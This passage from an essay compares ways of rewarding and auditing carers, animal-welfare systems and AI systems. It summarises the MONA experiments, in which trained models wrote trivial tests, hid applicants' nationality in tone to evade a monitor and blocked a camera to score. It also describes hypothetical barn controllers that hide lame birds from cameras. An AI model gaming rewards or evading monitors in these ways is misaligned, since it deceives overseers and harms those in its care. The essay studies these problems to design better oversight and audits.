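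Dawkins addresses these problems by asking whether the animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. The farmed mink might be healthy but lack something they want, since they would work hard for water they did not have. A broiler with unlimited feed might have what it wants even though its legs are failing. Asking both questions would catch either problem, but it does not settle how to weigh health against what the animals want. A designer still has to decide, for example, how much extra risk of injury to accept so that cows can go outside.

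Choices also become less informative once a system earns a reward for them. If a barn controller scored points whenever cows went to pasture, it could raise its score by making the barn uncomfortable. If a controller scored points when lame birds ate less painkiller, it could put the treated feed where the birds struggled to reach it. Designers can avoid this by running the choice tests separately and keeping the system from changing the options. They could then use the results to set requirements, such as keeping the pasture gate open in the evening.

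### Inferring goals from behaviour

An AI system could also infer what animals want by watching what they do all day, without setting up tests. It could use inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for this in 2000, noted that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. Their algorithms therefore favour rewards under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

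Animals make mistakes, so many later methods assume only that better options are more likely. For a cow at a weighted gate, such a model could be

chance of pushing = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v − cw))).

Here v is how much the cow values the pasture, w is the weight of the gate, c is how much she dislikes each kilogram, and β is how reliably she acts on what she wants. At the weight where she pushes the gate half the time, v equals cw, whatever β is. We can therefore use a demand test to measure value in units of effort without knowing how error-prone the cow is. If the average maximum weights in the cow study were these halfway points, pasture would be worth about 85% as much as fresh feed (31.2/36.9).

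However, the formula gives the same chances if v, c and β all change sign. The cow would then dislike pasture, enjoy pushing heavy gates and reliably do the opposite of what she wanted. No number of trials at the gate could rule this out.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward (what the agent wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. In the simplest case, the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

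Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A full account of the cow has to reproduce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the last three accounts below adds only a short instruction to that description.

| What the cow wants | How she acts on it |
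|---|---|
| Pasture, with little effort | Usually well, with some mistakes |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She simply behaves as she does |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

The first account is probably true, but it has to describe both her wants and her particular mistakes, so it may well be the longest.

The last account is too extreme to believe, but lesser errors could easily mislead a system. Caged mink often pace for long periods. A system that assumed mink do what they want would infer that they value pacing highly, and might give them a longer cage to pace in. Researchers usually treat such repetitive behaviour as a possible sign of frustration, but they rely on other knowledge about mink to interpret it that way.

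### What speech adds

The proof also applies to people, because speech is behaviour too, and someone could in principle always say the opposite of what they mean. But we normally assume that a person who says "I pressed the wrong button" is describing a mistake, which lets us separate the mistake from the goal. A mink cannot tell us that it paces without wanting to, so observers have to decide what counts as a mistake. They may rely on what they would want in its place, as the boy did when he tucked his frog into bed.

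We can recover an answer by making some assumptions, several of which the experiments already use. If we assume that cows dislike effort, the reversed explanation fails, and a cow that pushes a heavier gate wants what is behind it more. If we assume that a hungry animal wants food, we can use feed as a standard for comparison. Mason and colleagues also relied on a link between cortisol and frustration, which does not depend on how well the mink choose.

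Researchers could also study an animal's mistakes in choices where the right answer is fairly clear. Suppose a hen choosing between two piles of the same grain picks the larger one 95% of the time when it is on her right, but only 70% of the time when it is on her left. She probably has a bias to the right, and a system could correct for that bias when she chooses between a nest and a perch. The correction works only if she makes the same kind of mistake in both settings.

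These assumptions are reasonable, but they come from biology and from people's judgment about what matters. Designers of a system that learns from a hen's choices should state which assumptions it uses and test it on cases where the hen's wants are already clear.

### Whose interests should an AI system learn?

Some writers want future AI systems, mainly ones far more capable than a barn controller, to learn from animals on a much larger scale. Ziesche argues that aligning such systems only with human values would leave animals at risk. He proposes giving the systems raw data on animals' bodies and behaviour rather than people's conclusions, because people have an interest in meat, milk and land. The systems might then find patterns that people have missed, possibly by using inverse reinforcement learning.

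Raw data would remove some human bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the system would still need assumptions about which behaviour reflects what an animal wants. Ziesche also suggests letting a sufficiently intelligent system override animals' short-sighted preferences in favour of their long-term ones. A vet does this when she puts a cone on a dog to stop it licking a wound. But a system with this power could dismiss any inconvenient choice as a mistake. When cows kept pushing at the gate, it could decide that they would prefer the barn if they understood the risk of parasites. Someone other than the system would need to set limits on the override.

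Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* draws on three questions from the researcher Seth Baum that designers cannot leave to the system: whose interests count (standing), how to identify those interests (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designers of a barn controller, for example, must decide whether it serves only the hens or also the mice in the walls, whether to measure choices or lesions, and whether to help the average bird or the worst-off.

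Choices are especially hard to aggregate. If a mink pushes 1.25 kg to reach a reward and a cow pushes 31 kg, it does not follow that the cow wants her reward 25 times as much. Even within one herd, adding up the kilograms each cow pushes would give strong cows more influence than lame ones.

Moret mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should pursue what humans would agree on if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret wants the process to include all sentient beings directly. He sees excluding animals as a mistake similar to consulting only men and trusting them to care about women after enough reflection, which most people would reject.

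According to Moret, Yudkowsky replies that if animals' interests ought to count, well-informed humans would want the AI to count them. Russell has similarly argued that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that it is hard to justify building a system that cares about animals more than people do. Moret answers that this leaves animals dependent on how much humans would end up caring, and that factory farming gives little reason for confidence. That is a fair point about whether animals should count in their own right. But it is unclear what a hen would want if she knew more and thought for longer, or whether those would still be a hen's wishes. Moret accepts that other considerations could outweigh his case in practice.

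A 2026 essay from the animal protection group Anima International discusses how specific an AI's values should be, from broad principles such as compassion and fairness to particular outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. It proposes fixing the broad principles and leaving most of the difficult details to more capable future systems. It gives 98% confidence that AI should treat animals as sentient, but only 70% that AI should work to abolish their slaughter for food, clothing and research.

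Estimates of how much different animals can feel show why the author hesitates over details. The essay cites research by Rethink Priorities that puts a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering between 0.005 and 1.03 times a human's. A system weighing pigs against people could reach almost any conclusion, depending on which value in that range it used.

The author argues that current training methods cannot reliably give a language model such graded beliefs and may instead teach it habits that depend on the situation. In tests the author helped run, most models called animal welfare important when asked directly. They differed most in whether they defended it when it conflicted with something else or when the user objected. The author therefore suggests training on many practical cases most people can agree on, such as an AI purchasing agent that pays a reasonable amount more for higher-welfare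 eggs. The author does not know whether a model trained this way would handle the disputed cases well.

Even in the easy cases, a purchasing agent designed to help hens also has to know which eggs come from hens with better lives. If the label on the box is wrong, relying on it will not help the hens.

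## Experiments that compare rewarding inputs with rewarding outcomes

Neither the US nursing homes nor the European chicken rule shows whether it is better to reward inputs or outcomes, because the nursing homes gamed an input measure and an outcome measure, and the chicken rule mixes the two. A fair comparison would randomly assign carers who do the same work to be rewarded for either inputs or outcomes. The closest example is a trial of maternity care in India. AI developers face a similar choice between rewarding a language model for each step of its reasoning and rewarding it only for the final answer.

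### Two contracts for maternity care

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, randomly assigned private maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India, to an input contract, an outcome contract or a control group. They paid the input group for following recommended care before, during and after birth. They paid the outcome group for having few cases of postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), sepsis and newborn death. Providers in the outcome group could choose how to prevent these problems.

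The researchers verified care and health themselves, largely by interviewing mothers. Mothers could report whether they bled heavily and what the staff did about it, so the payments did not depend on providers' own reports. Newborns could not be interviewed, and the outcome contract covered them only through deaths, which are too rare to show how good one provider's care is. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about patients who cannot report on their own care.

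The input and outcome contracts reduced haemorrhage by similar amounts, but payments were four times as high under the outcome contract. If the two contracts prevented equal numbers of haemorrhages, the payment per haemorrhage prevented was also about four times as high under the outcome contract.

The result for outcome pay is uncertain. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care* (Mohanan, Miller and colleagues, 2016), reported that input pay reduced haemorrhage by 28% and that outcome pay did not improve health. An estimate that changes this much between analyses is probably imprecise, so the two contracts may still differ in their effects.

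Paying for outcomes also exposes providers to luck. Suppose that 22% of a careful provider's patients are expected to have a haemorrhage, compared with 30% of a careless provider's, and that each attends 25 births. About one time in five, the careful provider will have more cases than the careless one. With 400 births each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. People who dislike risk may want more money for bearing it, or may make less effort. The 2016 analysis found signs of reduced effort, as providers responded less to a contract under which their effort was more likely to go unrewarded. A machine need not dislike risk, but if it learned from 25 births at a time, it would often learn to favour the worse care.

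### Who knows what works

Economic theory suggests that the better contract depends on what the payer knows and can verify. If the payer knows which inputs work and can verify them, it should pay for inputs, because providers then give the right care without bearing the risk of outcomes they can't control. If the payer cannot verify inputs or knows too little about local conditions, paying for outcomes may be better. For example, guidelines recommend an injection of oxytocin, which makes the womb contract and reduces bleeding, but heat spoils the drug. A provider paid for inputs still earns the payment if the oxytocin has spoiled in a broken fridge, while a provider paid for outcomes has a reason to repair the fridge.

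*The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* argues that payers should generally give more weight to inputs, in the form of evidence-based process measures, than to outcomes. This is sensible for haemorrhage, where the evidence on treatment is good, but harder to apply to agitation in dementia, where the right response depends on why a particular resident is shouting.

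The theory also implies that skilled providers benefit most from the freedom an outcome contract gives them. Mohanan and colleagues found that providers with different qualifications did equally well under input pay, while those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under outcome pay. A 2019 version of the paper stated this more firmly and added that the better-qualified providers had used new strategies. The pattern fits the theory, but the experiment did not randomize qualifications. Better-qualified providers may also have had better equipment or healthier patients, which would make good outcomes easier to achieve.

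### Paying for children's weight

Small children cannot report how well they are fed, but their weight is easy to measure. *Impact of caregiver incentives on child health* (Singh and Masters, 2017) tested paying workers for outcomes in government childcare centres in Chandigarh, India. Each centre had one worker, who earned about 4,000 rupees (US$67) a month and looked after about 30 children. Workers at 76 centres drew lots for one of two bonuses. Half could earn 200 rupees for each child who moved to a better weight category over three months, minus 200 for each child who moved to a worse one, with a minimum total of zero. The other half received a flat 200 rupees. The researchers compared both groups with 84 centres in another part of the city, where workers received only their salaries.

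The trial shows the effect of making the money depend on outcomes rather than giving it unconditionally, but it does not compare rewarding outcomes with rewarding inputs. The table gives differences from the centres without a bonus.

| | Outcome pay | Flat bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight gain, first three months | 219 g | 123 g |
| Extra weight gain, next three months | 231 g | 196 g |
| Fall in share of children underweight, first three months | 5.6 points | 3.3 points |
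| Fall in share of children underweight, next three months | 5.2 points | 3.4 points |

Outcome pay did better than input pay in all four rows, but chance could explain every difference. It also cost more, with an average payout of nearly 600 rupees.

In the second three months, workers with the flat bonus received no new money, yet the children in their care gained almost as much as those under outcome pay. This may be because the workers' goodwill lasted. Some of the gain in both groups may also reflect a difference between areas, because the centres without a bonus were in a different area, which the researchers had not chosen at random. Weights had followed similar trends before the payments began, which makes this less likely.

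Children's height, for which nobody was paid, also improved by about a centimetre in the first three months. This gain is suspiciously large, because four-year-olds normally grow only about 1.5 to 2 centimetres in that time, so it is less reassuring than improvement in an unpaid measure usually is.

Singh and Masters made cheating difficult by hiring staff to weigh the children and having supervisors reweigh a random sample. They lowered the target weights for 24 short children so that reaching the target would not make a child overweight. They found no sign that workers kept thin children away on weighing days.

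Workers could still favour the children most likely to earn them money. Among moderately underweight children within a kilogram of the normal range, weight for age improved by 0.14 standard deviations under outcome pay and 0.08 with the flat bonus. Among those further away, it improved by 0.07 and 0.11 respectively. We would expect this pattern if workers concentrated on children near the normal range. The paper describes the first difference as significant, but its test gives a p-value of 0.31, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large.

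The children's diets changed in ways that their weight does not show. More mothers in both bonus groups than at the centres without a bonus began giving their children milk, porridge and traditional desserts at least twice a week, and fewer gave them green vegetables. The share giving vegetables fell by 10 percentage points under outcome pay and 15 with the flat bonus. Since the fall was no smaller with the flat bonus, paying for weight cannot fully explain it. However, workers in both groups had cards showing each child's target weight, which may have drawn attention to calories even when the bonus did not depend on weight.

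How a payer divides the money also affects children's outcomes. *Performance bonuses in the public sector* (Singh and Masters, 2020) reports a second trial, which compared two contests with the same budget of 600 rupees per worker. In one, the worker with the largest number of improved children in each neighbourhood took the whole prize. In the other, workers shared the prize in proportion to the number of children who had improved. The share of children who were underweight was 4.3 percentage points lower under the proportional scheme after three months, and 5.9 points lower after six. The difference came from lower-ranked workers, who had little chance of winning the single prize. Only 3 of 43 workers in the winner-take-all group received anything, compared with 16 of 42 in the proportional group.

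Both schemes still counted only children who crossed a threshold. Singh and Masters suggest that future contests could base rewards on a continuous measure, such as the average distance from a target weight. The same change would improve the mastitis alarm in the Welfare Quality protocol.

### Rewarding steps or answers

Many language models solve problems by writing out their reasoning. Under outcome supervision, developers reward only the final answer, and under process supervision they reward the individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the two rewards as

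outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each r is the score for one of the T steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines a compromise in which a checker labels only every kth step. A reasoning step resembles an input in care, since the developer judges what the model does rather than what results from it.

Early experiments gave some support to rewarding steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on steps and training only on final answers led to about the same share of correct answers on school maths problems, but that models trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to choose the best of many attempts at harder problems. A model trained on people's labels for individual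 steps chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers.

Developers have since relied heavily on outcome rewards in maths and programming, where software can check the result. *VeriGate* (2026) says that outcome rewards are hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but don't directly show which steps helped. It adds that step rewards do show this, but usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which the system can exploit. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), outcome rewards also leave room for shortcuts, such as recalling a memorised pattern, while step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning.

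Outcome rewards can teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work, yet the models also became better at finding the first mistake in it. On tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions, their accuracy at this rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, less than in maths. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the way agents fail. An agent may omit an action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

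The same difficulty arises in care. A nurse who never turns a bedridden patient may cause a pressure ulcer without making any wrong movement that an observer could mark. Rewarding the steps that staff take would miss this omission unless someone had listed turning as a required step.

### When good steps lead to a bad result

A system can also combine steps that each look acceptable into a plan that nobody wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximises

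reward now + expected later rewards.

With their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it instead maximises

reward now + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to, so a system gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked whether each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then earned high rewards for poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote programs that did better on held-out tests.

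In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

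The third was a simple grid game in which the system was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the block going in, but a system that obstructs the camera's view can score by pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms from the released data that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none.

Both methods used the same step-by-step feedback in the language-model experiments, so rewarding steps was not enough to prevent gaming. Gaming depended on whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. It returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model completed the task, because approval then depended on the outcome again.

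A barn controller might move the drinkers so that lame birds gather outside a camera's view, which would improve its gait score. Ordinary training would reinforce the move. Under MONA, a vet would judge the move beforehand and would probably see no benefit to the birds. But if she approved whatever had raised gait scores in earlier flocks, training would again reward moves like this one.

The method does not stop a trick that takes a single action, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. It also gives a system no reason to learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most gaming and the stakes were low.

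Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the game's perfect overseer with learned ones. The best of these produced no gaming, but the system did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. An overseer can prevent gaming just by failing to teach the system much. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might help.

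### How far the parallel holds

The advantage of outcome rewards in maths does not transfer directly to care, where inputs are often easier to check than outcomes. In maths, software can check the final answer, while judging the steps usually takes a learned model. A care inspector can measure a water trough or count nurses, but assessing the outcome may depend on an observer's opinion of a grimace. The maths results therefore support rewarding whatever people can check well, which in care may be an input.

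Inputs are less certain to help in care than in mathematical proofs. A valid step in a proof stays valid whatever follows, but an extra dose of sucrose may not relieve a baby's pain. An overseer can therefore approve steps in care sincerely and consistently and still be wrong about whether they help.

One midwife's results depend heavily on luck, but a system that ran a thousand barns could average much of that luck away. This would largely remove one of the main objections to outcome rewards, although errors that all the barns share would remain.

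Choosing between rewarding inputs and rewarding outcomes is harder when the AI system is more capable. In the maternity trial, providers' greater knowledge was a reason to pay for outcomes, because a skilled provider might find better methods than those in the guidelines. A capable AI system may find better methods too, but it can also find more ways to raise the score without helping anyone. Human providers may also be tempted to raise the score this way, but they have limited time to look for ways to do it and could lose their licences.

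A simple model shows how the two effects can pull apart. Suppose that an input reward makes a system follow established practice, which is worth 1 unit of welfare. With an outcome reward, the system instead considers n ideas and uses the one with the highest score. Most ideas are honest, with a score equal to their true value, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small share are tricks, which score higher than any honest idea but are worth 0. The expected welfare is then

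(1 − share of tricks)ⁿ × expected value of the best of n honest ideas.

| Ideas considered | Expected welfare if 1 in 100 is a trick | Expected welfare if 1 in 1,000 is a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.19 |

With 10 ideas, the outcome reward beats established practice in both columns. With 100, it does worse than established practice if 1 idea in 100 is a trick and much better if only 1 in 1,000 is. The numbers are invented, and real tricks can be harmful, not just worthless. But the model shows why an outcome reward that worked for human staff, or for an earlier AI system, may fail with a more capable system even if the measure hasn't changed.

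Approving actions in advance, as in MONA, removes many tricks but also some of the best legitimate ideas. Outside auditors could remove tricks without limiting the system to what an overseer already understands, but they would have to be able to recognise tricks and keep improving as the system does. With 1,000 ideas, the outcome reward is only slightly better than established practice, even if just 1 idea in 1,000 is a trick.

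## Auditing outcomes so that the measures stay honest

In an outcome audit, someone the carer doesn't control checks how those in its care are doing. Whether the audit works depends largely on who takes the measurements, who pays them, which cases they examine and what happens after a bad result. US nursing homes measured their own residents, which made cheating easy. An outside auditor may not help if the organisation being audited chooses and pays them.

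### Who pays the auditor?

The best causal evidence on keeping audits honest comes from factory pollution, not care. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had hired private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements.

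The experiment randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

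Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as compliant. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, with most readings just under it, but repeat checks found 59% of the plants above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

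Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

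The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and without repeat checks an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

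The same system would suit some outcomes in care, because a second assessor can weigh a resident again or re-examine a chicken's feet a few days later. A baby's grimace lasts seconds, so the auditor would need a video of it or a second observer in the room. Honest assessors also disagree more about a bird's gait than engineers do about readings from a chimney. The Gujarat bonus partly allowed for honest error by averaging the differences between the two sets of readings, so that random errors tended to cancel out and consistent under-reporting still showed up in the average.

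India has since adopted part of this design nationally. The Environment Audit Rules from its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors and bar them from having a financial interest in the project. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and mention audits that a project's own developer assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

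### Counting missed shots and bellows

In most US beef slaughterhouses, a worker stuns each animal with a captive-bolt gun, which should make it unconscious before others hoist and bleed it. Since 1999, restaurant chains have audited this work with a method that the animal scientist Temple Grandin designed. An auditor usually watches 100 animals and answers yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the first shot worked and whether the animal mooed or bellowed. The results in the table come from Grandin's *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter* (2012).

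| Standard for cattle | Plants meeting it in 1996 | Plants meeting it in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% stunned with one shot | 3 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| At most 3% vocalising at the stunning area | 3 of 7 | 31 of 32 |
| At most 1% falling | 4 of 5 | 30 of 32 |
| At most 5% moved with an electric prod | 1 of 4 | 26 of 32 |

The prod standard in the table is for an excellent rating, and a plant can pass with up to 25% of animals prodded. Every animal must be unconscious when workers hoist it, and any act of abuse, such as beating an animal, means automatic failure.

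Vocalising is a useful measure because many different faults cause it. Grandin's *Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (2005) cites a study in which 98% of the cattle that called during handling and stunning did so for an obvious reason, such as a missed shot, a slip or a prod. The average share of cattle vocalising fell from 7.7% in 1996 to 1.7% in 2002.

According to AVMA's *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*, when a plant failed an audit, McDonald's could suspend it for 30 or 60 days or drop it permanently, which could cost the plant millions of dollars. McDonald's removed one major plant in 1999. The early auditors worked for the companies that supplied the hamburger patties. Some customers saw this as a conflict of interest, and by 2005 the chains were using independent audit firms.

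Plants could choose their own remedies, and most were cheap. One plant installed a non-slip floor, a lamp and rubber stops on the gates. It also cut a small hole in a door so that cattle could see the animal ahead, a change that an inspector with an equipment checklist might never have thought of. The share of cattle prodded fell from 31% to 7%.

This evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment because there was no comparison group, the 1996 survey covered few plants, and a plant that lost its contract dropped out of later figures. In *Effect of animal welfare audits of slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2000), 17 of 22 plants already stunned more than 95% of cattle with one shot during the first six months of audits, so either plants improved very quickly or the 1996 sample was unusually bad. Grandin's *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements* (2012) also credits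 stricter enforcement by government vets. But three of the four new plants that joined the scheme in 2002 failed, and one of those three stunned only 19% of its cattle properly, so general progress in the industry is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Tightening one measure can also move the harm elsewhere. Grandin reports that when plants try to eliminate electric prods at the entrance to the stunning area, workers start abusing animals with other tools. This is one reason the pass mark for prods has stayed at 25%.

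### Good behaviour for the length of a visit

Workers can also behave well only while an auditor is there. *Video auditing goes mainstream*, Grandin's column in the trade magazine Meat+Poultry, describes workers who put their prods away when they see someone scoring and take them out again afterwards. When plants installed cameras, the recorded share of cattle prodded sometimes doubled at first, because the workers did not yet know that anyone was watching. In those plants, the earlier audits had missed half the prodding.

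Stunning scores usually stayed the same under video monitoring. They depend heavily on how well the plant maintains its stunning guns, and staff can't fix poor maintenance when an auditor walks in. Footpad lesions take time to develop, so they can't be changed quickly for a visit either. An auditor who can make only announced visits should therefore rely on signs that change slowly.

At the time of the column, 23 beef plants used remote video. Auditors at an outside firm scored 100 cattle a day at large plants and 50 at smaller ones, at times the workers could not predict. Grandin insists on outside auditors because plant managers lose interest. One early camera fed a screen in a manager's office until it broke about two months later, and no one repaired it. Grandin has a stake in the practice because she is a consultant to the video firm, according to Meat+Poultry's *Peace of mind using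 RVA*.

Workers also learn where the cameras point. In *Can Remote Video Auditing Replace In-Person Auditing of Animal Welfare?*, Grandin recalls footage in which cattle suddenly jumped into view at the entrance to a stunning box. Someone was obviously prodding them just outside the frame, but the auditor could not score it. *Humane Animal Handling Will Come With More Cameras, NAMA Says* (Food Safety News, 2012) reports that a Californian plant that used remote monitoring had to close for a week in August 2012 after an animal rights group secretly filmed inhumane handling there. Grandin would still visit every new supplier in person and film the whole site, so that later auditors could spot a new wall or a rerouted line.

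### How many checks are enough?

An auditor needs only a few random checks to catch widespread concealment. If a nursing home hides a share h of its serious falls, the chance that n checks find at least one hidden fall is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Share of falls hidden | Chance that 5 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 94% | 6 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

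The top row uses the share of falls that US homes failed to report. When the share is small, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share.

These figures hold only if the auditor draws falls from a list the home does not control, such as hospital admissions, because hidden falls are missing from the home's own list. Examining randomly chosen residents would also work, but it takes longer. If 6% of residents have a serious fall and homes hide 43% of those falls, only 2.6% of residents have a hidden fall, and the auditor needs 115 checks instead of 6.

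One hidden fall may also be an honest mistake, so a penalty should usually depend on the rate of hidden falls, which takes a larger sample to estimate. Even with 100 animals, chance affects the result of a slaughterhouse audit. A plant that really stuns 97% of cattle with one shot will pass the 95% standard about 92% of the time. A plant at exactly 95% will pass about 62% of the time, and one at 90% only about 6%. A single audit therefore identifies bad plants well but is poor at detecting small differences between acceptable ones.

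Even a good audit can miss very rare events. Across 266 audits between 1999 and 2002, auditors found nine cattle with signs of consciousness after hoisting. They watched at most 100 animals per audit, so the rate was about one in 3,000. At this rate, a plant that killed 250 cattle an hour would hoist a conscious animal about once every 12 hours, and an audit of 100 animals would miss the problem 97% of the time. Auditors who score 100 animals a day by video would see, on average, one case every 30 working days.

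### Patients who start out sicker

Outcomes also depend on how healthy those receiving care were at the start. Suppose that very premature babies have a 20% risk of death and slightly older ones a 5% risk, and that two hospitals each treat 60 babies.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Babies at 20% risk | 40 | 10 |
| Babies at 5% risk | 20 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 9 | 4.5 |
| Actual deaths | 8 | 6 |
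| Actual ÷ expected | 0.89 | 1.33 |

Hospital A has more deaths than B but fewer than expected, while B has more than expected. Even so, a hospital of average quality with B's patients would have six or more deaths 29% of the time, so an auditor should look further before blaming B.

Hospitals can also game the adjustment. If B recorded 15 of its lower-risk babies as high-risk, its expected deaths would rise to 6.75 and its ratio would fall to 0.89, the same as A's. The auditor therefore needs an independent record of each baby's condition at birth. For testing an AI system, choosing at random which babies or barns get it is safer still, as in the FiO2-C trial of automatic oxygen control. The groups should then start out similar in every respect, including those nobody recorded.

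### Why a held-out measure wears out

Auditors of an AI system can use a held-out measure, meaning one never used to train, steer or reward the system. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a simple calculation to show why keeping the measure out of training matters. The essay is about AI systems with the wrong goals, but the same calculation applies to barn controllers. Suppose only 10% of the controllers a company designs are good for the birds, and a check of the birds' gait passes 90% of the good controllers and 10% of the bad ones.

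If the company discards every controller that fails and tries an unrelated design, 9 good and 9 bad designs out of 100 pass, so a controller that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the company instead trains each controller until it passes, and a bad controller can learn to pass with a small change, such as keeping lame birds away from the camera, nearly all the bad ones will pass too. The chance that a passing controller is good then drops back to about 10%.

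Most companies would do something in between. They would look at why a controller failed, adjust it and test it again. They would learn a little from each round about what passes the check, so bad controllers would pass more often.

| Bad controllers that pass | Chance that a passing controller is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

Discarding failures has limits too, because it helps only if some of the designs are good. A company whose designs all share one flaw gains nothing by trying another. The essay concedes that if 1% of systems are good and these are only twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and that what developers leave out of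 training determines how well they can measure the result.

Whoever is responsible for care has to act on a bad audit, even if doing so makes the measure less useful for later audits. If auditors find lame birds, the farmer has to help them. But the company can respond by withdrawing the controller and returning to the old settings, without retraining the controller on the gait scores. If the company does retrain on them, the next audit needs a different measure, such as how long the birds stand in shallow water. Auditors can also keep measures useful for longer by holding several in reserve and telling the company only whether it passed.

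A check also needs testing before anyone relies on it. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. With no false alarms, 5% of systems would be faulty in the first case and about 3% in the second. The essay proposes introducing known faults and counting how many the test detects. For a camera that scores gait, a vet could pick out 50 lame birds and see how many the camera flags.

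### When the system can reach the sensor

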